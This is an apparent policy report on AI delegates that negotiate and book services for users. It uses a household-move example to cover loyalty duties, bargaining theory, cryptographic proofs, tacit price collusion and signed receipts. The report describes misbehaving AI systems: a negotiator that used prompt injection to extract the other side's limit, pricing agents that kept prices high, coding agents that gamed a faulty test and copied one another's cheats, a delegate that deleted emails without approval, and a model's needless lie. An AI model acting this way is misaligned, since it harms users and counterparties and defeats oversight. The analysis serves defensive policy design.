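Communication may help more than anonymity. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain in the short run by betraying a cooperative partner. When people could exchange one message with the AI before playing, cooperation rose from 49 to 84 per cent, which was no lower than with a human partner. The study tested only one model, which acted as its messages said it would. People might learn to be warier of delegates that break their word.

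AI systems also behave differently depending on what they are told about a counterparty. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a game about contributing to a common fund. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, rather than "another AI agent", significantly changed how much it cooperated. The study didn't include human opponents, so it is unclear whether the removal firm's delegate would offer Maria a better price if she negotiated herself.

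If disclosure carries a penalty, an operator gains by hiding its delegate while its competitors declare theirs. That is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory rather than voluntary. The penalty may also shrink as delegates become common. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the gap was about half as large when two of the three players carried the AI label as when only one did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

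### Conflicts of interest and the duty of loyalty

Maria also needs to know about financial interests on her own side. If her delegate rejects the £900 firm and picks an equally good one that charges £1,100 and pays the operator a 10 per cent commission, an honest notice to her would include the £110 the operator earned.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), accepts that such notices are useful but argues that they leave the conflict in place. A notice helps people only if they have the time and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they read. With a delegate, the user may also never see the rejected options, so Maria could read about the £110 commission without learning of the £900 quote. The brief's main commercial example is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can recommend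 and buy products. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the system weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

They therefore propose a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy delegates, beginning in fields such as health care and finance. It has at least four parts:

- The company discloses any commercial relationship that could influence the delegate, such as a referral fee.
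- It doesn't allow the delegate to steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- It uses the data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
- It obtains the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would derive this duty from existing agency law, because a principal must directly control the agent, and users don't control operators in that way. *Agents Aren't Agents* is more hopeful about companies that sell representation as a service. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the US Congress to impose the duty by statute, modeled on the 1974 law on employee pensions, which makes a company responsible only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would similarly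 ban delegates from benefiting at their users' expense.

The case for a duty of loyalty is strongest when there is no commission to disclose. Riedl and Desai imagine a delegate choosing the more expensive of two identical phonographs because its seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause the delegate's training taught it to favour. A list of the operator's business partners would not reveal this preference, but the choice would still breach a duty to act for the user's benefit.

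However, a user who can't see the rejected quotes can't tell whether the delegate was disloyal. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the loss in each case is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. They would require companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, of serious incidents, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from instructions. That should work fairly well for accidents, such as when a delegate deleted a researcher's emails in February 2026 after she had told it to wait for approval. But an operator that deliberately favours its partners is unlikely to report itself. A regulator could instead compare thousands of bookings. If a delegate picked the commission-paying firm in 80 per cent of cases where two firms were equally good, the regulator would have evidence that no single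 customer could collect.

A strict ban on commissions could also leave some users worse off. In the first example, Maria would save money by paying the operator a £110 fee and booking the £900 firm, for a total of £1,010 instead of £1,100. But if the commission-paying firm charged £950, the operator would earn £95 and Maria would lose only £50 compared with the cheaper firm. Replacing the commission with a £95 fee would then raise her total from £950 to £995, even if she booked the cheaper firm. The HAI proposal allows for this because it targets hidden conflicts and material harm, but somebody must then decide whether a £50 loss is material.

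There is also some evidence that disclosure can work when it states the delegate's goal. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Erlei of markets in which an expert, such as a car mechanic, knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. Well-meaning experts could outcompete selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model with a written goal that customers could see. When customers could not see the goal, they trusted AI experts less than human ones. Knowing the delegate's goal might therefore help Maria more than a list of her operator's partners. She would still need some assurance that the delegate follows the goal, which is easier to provide in an experiment than in a commercial product whose operator can change its instructions at any time.

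### A proposal for voting delegates

A voting delegate with a conflict of interest can recuse itself, which means standing aside from the decision. Polkadot, a blockchain network, lets holders of its digital token vote on how to run the network or delegate their votes to others. In September 2025 the company Clawbird proposed the *Governance Integrity Framework for Delegated Systems*, which covered both human and AI delegates.

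For each decision, every delegate would have to publish its complete delegation chain, the role of each participant, and any financial ties between them. An AI delegate would also have to disclose whether a person could override it, under what conditions, and how often anyone had done so. It would need automatic triggers for recusal, and a conflict of interest anywhere in the chain would disqualify every delegate in it. For example, if an AI delegate passed its vote to a second one whose operator would profit from the outcome, neither could vote.

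The plan requires much more than the removal firm needs, which is reasonable for votes that affect every token holder. But parts of the plan are impractical. Delegates would have to quantify each participant's contribution to a decision, and it is hard to say what a figure such as "40 per cent language model" would mean. Recusal also takes a vote away from the people who delegated it, unless they have time to cast it themselves.

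The proposal failed, apparently because it expired without a decision. Polkassembly, the site that hosted the discussion, gives no vote count and lists it as "Timed Out," Polkadot's label for such referendums. One of the few comments came from a group called Le Nexus, which did not understand the proposal's value and found it hard to read.

### Why a rule to reveal the limit price fails

Requiring delegates to state their limits would tempt both sides to lie, because nobody can check what those limits really are. If both sides were truthful, Maria's delegate would name £1,200, the firm's would name £900, and they would settle at the midpoint, £1,050. But if Maria claims a limit of £1,000, the midpoint falls to £950 and she saves £100. The firm may likewise claim that it needs £1,100. There is then no price both claimed limits allow, and the two sides lose a booking worth £300 to them together.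 An honest delegate doesn't solve this, because Maria can give it a false limit, which it will repeat in good faith.

One pricing rule does make honesty safe, because neither side can improve its own price by lying. Maria pays the firm's stated minimum, £900, and the firm receives Maria's stated maximum, £1,200. Someone else has to supply the £300 difference. Under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, some worthwhile trades must fail without this outside subsidy.

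The loss is easy to calculate in a standard case. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c be independent, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gain from a trade is d = v − c, and positive gains of size d occur with probability density 1 − d. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be:

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 0 to 1, = 1/6

In the best voluntary procedure without a subsidy, the two sides trade only if the gain is at least 1/4:

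∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to 1, = 9/64

Dividing 9/64 by 1/6 gives 27/32, so the traders get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Nearly 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail, but only 16 per cent of the gains are lost because the failed trades are the least valuable ones.

Splitting the difference can achieve this result even though both sides exaggerate. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson showed in 1983 that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy if the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, where v is the buyer's value and c is the seller's cost, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Maria's value and the firm's cost could each lie anywhere from £600 (0 on the scale) to £1,400 (1 on the scale). If Maria's value is £1,200, her delegate offers about £1,067. If the firm's cost is £900, its delegate asks for £1,000, and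 they settle at about £1,033. But if the firm's cost is £1,050, its delegate asks for £1,100 and the deal fails, although any price between £1,050 and £1,200 would have suited both.

Even if a rule could force the true figures into the open, the results might be worse. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, gave ten language models the roles of buyers and sellers and varied what they knew about each other. In the bargaining test, two copies of the same model negotiated the price of one item. Some pairs learned only that a profitable price existed, while others saw both private figures. Each negotiation received a score from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. (With Maria's £1,200 and the firm's £900, a price of £1,150 would score 0.56.)

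With up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.83 when it saw the exact figures and 0.71 when it knew only that a deal was possible. But seeing the exact figures lowered Grok 4.7's average from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when participants saw only the order of everyone's values and costs, but 64.1 per cent when they saw the exact amounts. Profitable trades failed because sellers asked for more than buyers offered.

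A hint that a deal is possible therefore looks safer than full disclosure, at least for some models. But Erdogan and colleagues knew the true figures and could guarantee that the hint was correct. A real mediator would have to rely on what Maria and the firm told it, and both would have reasons to exaggerate. Repeated hints can also reveal a private limit. If the firm could keep asking whether Maria's limit was above some figure, five yes-or-no answers would narrow a range of £800 to £25.

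### Proving a fact without revealing the rest

Some private facts are easier to handle because a trusted institution can certify them. The removal firm may reasonably want to know that Maria can pay £950, and her bank can confirm that. Selective disclosure is a group of cryptographic methods that let her prove this fact without showing her balance. A common version works as follows:

1. The bank writes separate statements about Maria: her name, her address, and that her account holds at least £500, at least £1,000 and at least £2,000.
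2. It adds a different long random number to each statement, computes a hash of each combination, and signs the list of hashes.
3. Maria's delegate sends the firm the signed list, together with the statement "at least £1,000" and the random number that belongs to it.
4. The firm computes the hash itself, finds it on the list and checks the bank's signature. It cannot work out the other statements by guessing, because it doesn't have their random numbers.

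This method can only reveal or withhold a whole statement, so the bank has to prepare the thresholds in advance. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need preset thresholds. The bank signs a sealed version of the exact balance. The delegate then proves that the balance minus £950 can be written as a binary number of a fixed length, without showing any of the digits. This is impossible if the balance is below £950. The firm learns only that the balance is high enough.

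Maria needs neither method for an ordinary card payment, because the payment company checks the funds. Selective disclosure is more useful when no intermediary does this, or for facts other than money. The European Commission suggests that delegates could use signed attestations from the EU's digital identity wallets to prove their identity, attributes and authority. Maria's delegate might then prove that it acts for a real person who has authorised it to book a removal, before it gives her name.

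A proof of funds can still mislead the firm or expose Maria. It shows only that the money was in the account when the bank signed, and she could spend it an hour later. If the firm needs certainty, it should ask the bank to reserve the sum. A delegate that proves funds of £1,200 in response to a £950 quote also reveals that Maria can pay more, so it should prove only the amount quoted. And if the delegate shows the same signed list to all five removal firms, they can compare copies and recognise the same customer. The bank can prevent this by issuing a batch of lists with fresh random numbers and letting the delegate use each list once.

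## How delegates may treat one another

A proof of funds shows the removal firm that Maria can pay, but it doesn't set rules for how the two delegates bargain. Delegates with perfect credentials can still lie, hide instructions in a message or keep prices high at everyone else's expense.

### When an offer binds

In English and American law, a contract normally forms when one side accepts the other's offer, and the side that made the offer can withdraw it until then. If the firm offers £950 and promises to hold that price until Wednesday, it can usually withdraw the offer on Tuesday, unless Maria gave something in return for the promise.

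When delegates bargain in ordinary sentences, it is hard to tell when one has accepted an offer. "£950 sounds good, I'll check the date" could mean yes or maybe. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers haggle over cars, electronics and property, and they needed a separate language model to read each reply and decide whether the buyer had accepted, refused or done neither.

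A rule that only signed orders are binding avoids most of this trouble. The firm makes an offer by signing an order, and Maria's delegate accepts by signing it too, provided that the delegate's mandate passes the firm's checks. A protocol could also require the firm to honour its signed price until a stated time. The firm would have to keep a van free until then for a customer who may not book, so an hour is more realistic than a week.

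Maria takes a risk too, because her delegate can commit her to a deal while she is asleep. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models trade their belongings for a week without seeking approval for any deal. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee got a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, caused some customers' accounts to buy from the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Traders normally can't enforce a price they know is a mistake, but two programs had made these trades without anyone watching. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore considered what the programmer of B2C2's software had known, and ruled against Quoine.

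The programmer's knowledge is a sensible test for software that follows fixed rules, but the developers of a language model cannot foresee the individual bargains it makes. If the firm's delegate quotes £95 instead of £950, it would be better to require Maria's delegate to query a price so far below the other quotes, and to let the firm cancel if her delegate didn't.

### Bluffing and lying

Bargaining has always involved some concealment. Maria's delegate may open at £800, keep quiet about her £1,200 limit and say that £950 is more than she hoped to pay. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to be truthful, but a remark about what a client would settle for doesn't ordinarily count as a statement of fact under those rules, because other negotiators don't take it literally.

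Inventing a rival quote of £850 is different, and so is telling the firm that a fourth-floor flat is on the ground floor. If the firm agrees to a price because of such a lie, English law may let it cancel the contract or claim damages.

Statements about authority are less clear. "I can't go above £1,000" might mean that Maria has forbidden it, or only that the delegate would rather not. A delegate should be free to keep its limit private but not to misstate it. If delegates misstate their limits, firms will learn to ignore everything a delegate tells them about its mandate.

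Delegates also say false things for no strategic reason. While two of the models in Project Deal were arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one blamed a delay on having been busy since moving into a new place, which it had not done. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. The remark did no harm, but the same habit could lead a delegate to cite a rival quote that doesn't exist. A rule against deception should therefore depend on whether the statement was false, whether the delegate had any basis for it and whether the firm relied on it. These are easier to establish than whether the delegate meant to deceive.

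### Instructions hidden in the other side's messages

A delegate can also get information by taking control of the other side's software. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for 451 AI negotiators. The AIs negotiated 180,098 times over furniture, a rental contract and a job.

"Inject+Voss", one of the negotiators that won the best terms for itself, began with a prompt injection that made the other side reveal what it was prepared to offer. If the other side then proposed anything worse, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation author Chris Voss. If the removal firm used this trick on Maria's delegate, it would learn about the £1,200 and hold out for it. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh points out that a human negotiator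 would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, whereas developers design language models to follow instructions.

The rule has to bind both sender and recipient. A delegate must not send text meant to control the other delegate rather than inform it. It must also treat whatever its counterparty sends as information and take instructions only from its principal and its operator. It can still answer the counterparty's ordinary questions, such as which floor the flat is on.

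No current model follows the second half of this rule perfectly, so it helps to keep secrets away from the negotiating model. Ordinary code could store Maria's limit and give the model only the next offer it may make, so that an injection couldn't extract the limit from the model. But without the limit, the model can't plan its concessions well.

Hard bargaining doesn't need a similar ban, because delegates that use it already risk losing the deal. In the competition, dominant negotiators got better terms when they reached a deal, but they deadlocked more often. Warm negotiators, which asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, reached more deals and did better overall. In Project Deal, telling a model to be aggressive made no significant difference to its prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen.

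Injection may also have a drawback for the delegate that uses it, since Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart satisfaction. But Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters, so dissatisfied counterparts had no chance to avoid it next time. Maria moves once in five years, so she would have little chance to do so either.

### When one side has the better model

A stronger model can get a better price without breaking any of these rules. Anthropic ran four copies of the Project Deal market. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

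For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The participants didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them.

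*The Automated but Risky Game* suggests that the seller's model matters more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyers obtained discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. Those models are now old, and Project Deal found no such imbalance. Some buyers in the first study also exceeded their budgets, which a signed spending limit would have prevented.

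A better model can gain without making the other side worse off. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues asked groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player valued the chips differently, so a good trade left both sides richer. When players could hand their turn to a Delegate, the surplus of people who made their own moves rose by 21.6 per cent, apparently because the Delegates offered better trades.

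The evidence that Delegates helped groups overall is weak. The chance of seeing a gain this large if they made no difference was 3.3 per cent, but 10 per cent after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment.

The Advisor and the Coach ran on the same model as the Delegate but produced no clear gain, because people often changed or ignored the model's suggestions. This may be a reason not to make principals approve every offer. But players had only 60 seconds a turn and spent about 10 of them waiting for the model, so people with more time might use the advice better. Players also liked being in control, with 44 per cent preferring the Advisor and 19 per cent the Delegate.

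One side having a better model is a poor reason to cancel a bargain. English courts don't set a contract aside merely because one side negotiated better, and if they did, anyone could escape a bad price by claiming the other side had better software. But relying on complaints to reveal the disadvantage won't work, because people who don't notice a loss won't complain. An operator that sells several models could run the same set of test negotiations with each and publish the average difference in price. Customers could then see how much the cheaper subscription is likely to cost them in worse deals.

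### High prices without an agreement

Some agreements between rival firms' delegates are harmless. For example, two removal firms might share a job that needs two vans. But competition law forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or rig bids, and a firm is still responsible if its software made the agreement. Delegates can also keep prices high without communicating, which makes the law difficult to apply.

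Economists have long known why this is possible. Suppose two removal firms each earn £200 a day while both keep their prices high. A firm that undercuts its rival earns £300 that day, but the rival retaliates and both earn £100 a day from then on. Let H be the daily profit at high prices, D the one-day profit from undercutting, C the profit under competition, and δ the value today of a pound earned tomorrow. Keeping prices high pays if:

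H/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δC/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (D − H)/(D − C) = (300 − 200)/(300 − 100) = 0.5

Any firm that values a pound tomorrow at 50p or more today therefore does better by not starting a price war. It needs to see its rival's prices, but the two firms don't have to talk.

Sara Fish and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment and partly repeats it. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Prices were above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested, and were much higher when the instructions stressed protecting long-run profit than when they mentioned the benefits of undercutting. The researchers then reset some runs to an earlier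 point and inserted a concern about price wars into a model's notes. The model's next price rose, which suggests that concern about retaliation partly caused the high prices.

Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the profit-protecting instructions and in 29 per cent with the others.

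In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices last when the sellers differ. They told some models to plan for the long run and others to focus mainly on immediate profit. They ran their main experiments on an open model based on DeepSeek-R1 and repeated a few with GPT-5-mini.

| Sellers | Price compared with the competitive level, open model | GPT-5-mini |
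|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | +22% | +57% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One sees less of its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Two patient sellers with models of different sizes | +21% | – |
| Three patient sellers | +36% | – |
| Four patient sellers | +11% | – |
| Five patient sellers | +3% | – |

If the competitive price for Maria's move were £900 and the same percentages applied, two firms would charge her about £1,098, three would charge £1,224, which is above her limit, and five would charge £927. A real removal market is much more complicated than this game, but her list of five firms looks like useful protection. Differences between sellers are less reassuring. With the open model, a difference in patience or data cut the overcharge by more than half, but a difference in model size barely changed it. GPT-5-mini kept prices at least 36 per cent too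 high even when the sellers differed in patience or data.

The way a firm sets up its model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer, which usually pushes prices down towards cost. Models that chose a new price every round after reading the full history of both firms' prices kept prices high. Models that received only a summary of their own results and updated their strategy every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves.

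A ban on agreeing to collude cannot sensibly apply to delegates that never agreed to anything. The main American statute covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it generally lets a firm adapt on its own to what its rivals do. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason. Rules can still govern firms' decisions about their delegates, such as what data and instructions to give them. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt will miss part of the cause.

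The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is a precedent for restricting data because it targeted the use of competitors' private information. The experiment in which one seller saw less of its rival's history offers some support for this approach, at least for the open model.

Instructions are easier to change, but the evidence on their effects conflicts. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, two patient sellers went from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but left some of them too high. A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to write such an instruction, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has written one.

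Garra had more success with two other remedies. Charging the sellers expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a seller that set its prices at random worked even better. But Keppo and colleagues found that adding a third patient seller raised prices, so a new firm may not help much if it uses the same delegate as everyone else.

### When one delegate's cheating spreads

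Delegates on the same side can also lead one another astray. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and would reject correct code. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code that gamed the test.

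In the main team experiment, agents shared a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work and 7 per cent of those working alone.

Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from cheating, because the record still showed them how. A note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw the results in the record still cheated.

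Suppose Maria's delegate has three insurance sub-delegates that share a log of the quotes they obtain. One gets a low price by telling an insurer that Maria owns nothing valuable, although she owns a piano. If the log shows that answer next to the price, the other two may copy it, and none of the three quotes would cover the piano. Correcting the entry afterwards may not be enough, so the operator should remove the false answer from what the sub-delegates can read and keep the full log for whoever investigates. The sub-delegates then lose the chance to learn from the mistake, so the operator has to teach them the lesson in another way.

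Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, most agents cheated even after a warning. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after agents first saw the cheat, 30 per cent were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent if the honest agents posted warnings.

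Every agent in these experiments was told not to cheat, so rules for individual delegates are not enough for most of the models Vaid tested. The group also needs rules about what goes into shared records, who must raise an alarm and how operators test delegates together before using them. A better model might make some of these rules unnecessary. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

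These agents were also teammates on coding problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it doesn't follow that 94 per cent of rival firms' delegates would copy a lie about a piano.

A company can impose group rules on its own delegates, but not on delegates that others run. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish delegates that one organisation governs, delegates from several organisations under agreed rules, and delegates that meet on the open internet with no common authority. Maria's three sub-delegates could come from three companies. Unless those companies have agreed on rules in advance, none of them can both correct the shared log and withdraw a sub-delegate that keeps lying.

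### Neutral mediators

Several of these problems are easier to solve if the delegates never talk to each other directly. In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each delegate shares information confidentially with a neutral mediator, which proposes a deal. If the mediator passes on only prices, dates and other fixed fields, the delegates can't send each other hidden instructions. The difference between Maria's model and the firm's also matters less, because the same mediator looks for a deal on behalf of both.

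The mediator then becomes the weak point, because it holds both sides' limits. One successful attack or dishonest employee could expose the limits of thousands of customers. The mediator may also favour the removal firms over Maria, because they use it every day.

Confidentiality could also help people collude. Five removal firms could tell a mediator their costs, let it recommend a common price and leave no messages between them for an investigator to find. Forethought's sketch partly addresses this because a trusted outsider runs the mediator and the principals approve each deal. The outsider could refuse to pass prices between competitors, and the approvals would show who was responsible. However, a cartel could avoid these safeguards by using a less scrupulous mediator.

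The price experiments suggest that secret channels would do most harm when there are several competing sellers. Two sellers kept prices high without a private channel, so secrecy would add little there, but five sellers failed to, and a secret channel might give them what they lacked. The law should therefore protect confidential talks between buyers and sellers, but require anyone who mediates between competitors to keep a record that a competition authority can open.

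### Commitments and reputation

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalises breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. If Maria's delegate could reserve the same Saturday with three firms, each firm might ask for a £50 deposit that it keeps if she cancels late. Maria might want protection too, so a payment company could hold her £950 until the furniture arrives. These arrangements tie up money, and they still apply when circumstances change. If the sale of her old flat falls through, Maria loses her deposit even though she has done nothing dishonest.

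A principal can also use a commitment to force concessions from the other side. If Maria locks her delegate so that it can never pay more than £920, and proves this to the firm, a firm that would accept £900 has good reason to give in. But if the firm has already locked its own delegate to accept no less than £1,180, they lose a deal that would have benefited both. Rules should therefore allow commitments to carry out a deal more readily than commitments to refuse one. A protocol could, for example, require delegates to refer a deadlock to their principals before walking away.

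Reputation can deter cheating without tying up money, but only if identities last. Suppose a firm gains £150 by tricking Maria's delegate, and the bad review costs it £30 on each of its next ten jobs. The firm loses £150 overall. If it can start again under a new name for £20, it makes £130 instead. A reputation should therefore belong to the registered company behind a delegate, because a company is harder to replace than a cryptographic key. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, since customers have no reason to trust them yet.

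A lasting identity helps Maria avoid a dishonest firm, but it also hinders competition by helping firms recognise and punish a rival that cut its prices. A public reputation system should therefore record broken promises and false statements, but not the prices a firm charged.

### Designing the market

The market can also limit what delegates do to one another. Maria could ask her five firms for sealed bids and have ordinary code open them at noon. Speed and persuasive talk would then give no firm an advantage, and the firms would not see one another's bids. Sealed bids suit a standard move better than an unusual one, though, because a firm with unanswered questions about the piano will raise its price to cover the risk.

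*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers designs for economies of delegates. In one example, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation. The assistant whose user cares less gives way, and the other pays it in a special currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. If every user started with the same amount, a rich user could not win every time. But users with better models would still spend theirs more cleverly, and the equality would disappear as soon as people could buy the currency with ordinary money.

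A separate currency might also limit the damage from accidents. Tomašev and colleagues expect assistants to negotiate faster and faster, and compare this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have driven prices down faster than people could react. They call a market "permeable" if it transmits such shocks to the rest of the economy. Limits on exchanging the delegates' currency for pounds would make the market less permeable, but it has to stay partly permeable to be useful, because a removal firm can't buy diesel with tokens that only delegates accept.

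## How a delegate's actions are recorded and checked

Suppose the removal van doesn't arrive on 19 December, and the firm claims that Maria's delegate booked it for the 20th. Settling this means establishing which system made the booking, on whose authority, using what information and with what result. A record of the booking alone is not enough because, as Bucci and Lu point out, it doesn't show whether the booking was within the authority the system had been given.

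Good records also make it hard for people to deny what they did, a property that engineers call non-repudiation. The firm cannot credibly deny that it accepted the booking, and Maria cannot credibly claim that she never granted the authority or that somebody else's delegate used it.

### A receipt for Maria's booking

A receipt is a signed record of an action, the authority it relied on and its result. Maria's could look like this:

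| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Book a van for 19 December at £950 |
| Acting delegate | The public key of Maria's delegate |
| Operator | The operator's name and registered key |
| Authority | Hash of Maria's mandate |
| Information used | Hashes of the quotes received and of the firm's final order |
| Checks | Mandate valid and not revoked, firm on the list, amount approved by the payment company |
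| Result | Booking accepted, with the firm's reference number |
| Time | 10:42 on 8 December 2026, with a timestamp from an outside service |
| Previous entry | Hash of the entry before this one in the delegate's log |
| Signatures | Maria's delegate and the removal firm |

Several people have submitted receipt formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, as Internet drafts. These are individual proposals, not standards. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a receipt that records who made the decision, which tool or resource it concerned, the result of the policy check and the time. Anyone can check such a receipt without contacting the company that issued it. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) links the decision to the evidence behind it and allows outside timestamps, because an operator can set its own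 clock to any time. *XAIP Receipts* (xkumakichi, 2026) uses hashes in place of the contents and lets both sides sign. According to *CCS Runtime Verification Receipt* (2026), another draft describes a broader audit architecture, with one type of record for actions and another for changes in authority, such as Maria revoking her mandate.

The second signature matters most in the dispute over the date. If only Maria's delegate signed, its operator could produce a receipt for a booking the firm never accepted. When both sides sign the same text, neither can change the 19th to the 20th on its own.

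A hash-linked log protects the order and completeness of the entries. Each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry₃)

Suppose entry₂ is a £900 quote that the delegate rejected in favour of a firm that pays commission to the delegate's operator. If the operator later deletes the quote, h₂ and h₃ no longer match the entries. The operator could hide this by recalculating every hash from h₂ on, so somebody else needs to hold a recent hash. If Maria's phone saves the latest hash every evening, she can detect changes to any entry except those made since the last save.

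These methods reveal later changes to a log, but they cannot reveal an action that the operator never logged or an entry that was false from the start. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes the same objection to a provider's signed receipt, which is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. If both delegates keep signed receipts of their messages, an investigator can compare them and find an entry missing from one side. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes software that signs such a receipt for every A2A message it sends or receives. Each receipt is tied to a hash of the message, the other system's verified key and the task number.

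For most companies, the log is still the only evidence available. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, does not log model calls by default. An operator that waits for a complaint before turning logging on will have no record of the booking.

### Inspecting the result

Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to check a delegate's work: inspecting the result, asking a trusted third party, requiring a cryptographic proof, and rewarding several checkers for reaching agreement.

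Direct inspection requires the mandate, the receipt and the result. Ordinary code compares the date, firm and price with Maria's instructions. Her delegate can then check whether the insurance policy covers the piano. The first check takes almost no computation, and the second takes one call to a language model. Together they establish only that the documents match the written requirements.

Inspection works best when mistakes show up quickly, as they do when a programmer runs tests on new code. Maria won't know whether the removal firm is careful until the 19th, and she may discover a gap in the insurance only when she makes a claim. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a dishonest delegate could hide instructions in its work to mislead an AI checker. An insurance summary, for example, might contain a hidden instruction to report that everything is covered.

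Watching a delegate as it works can catch a mistake earlier but takes more effort. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, so a log entry such as "I chose this firm for its careful handling of pianos" is weak evidence of why the delegate chose that firm.

### Asking a trusted third party

If Maria's delegate cannot judge the policy, it can send the document and a list of her belongings to an insurance broker, who reads both and signs an opinion. The opinion's reliability depends on the broker's skill and independence, and the cost can be out of proportion to the job. For example, a £40 fee would add 44 per cent to the price of a £90 policy.

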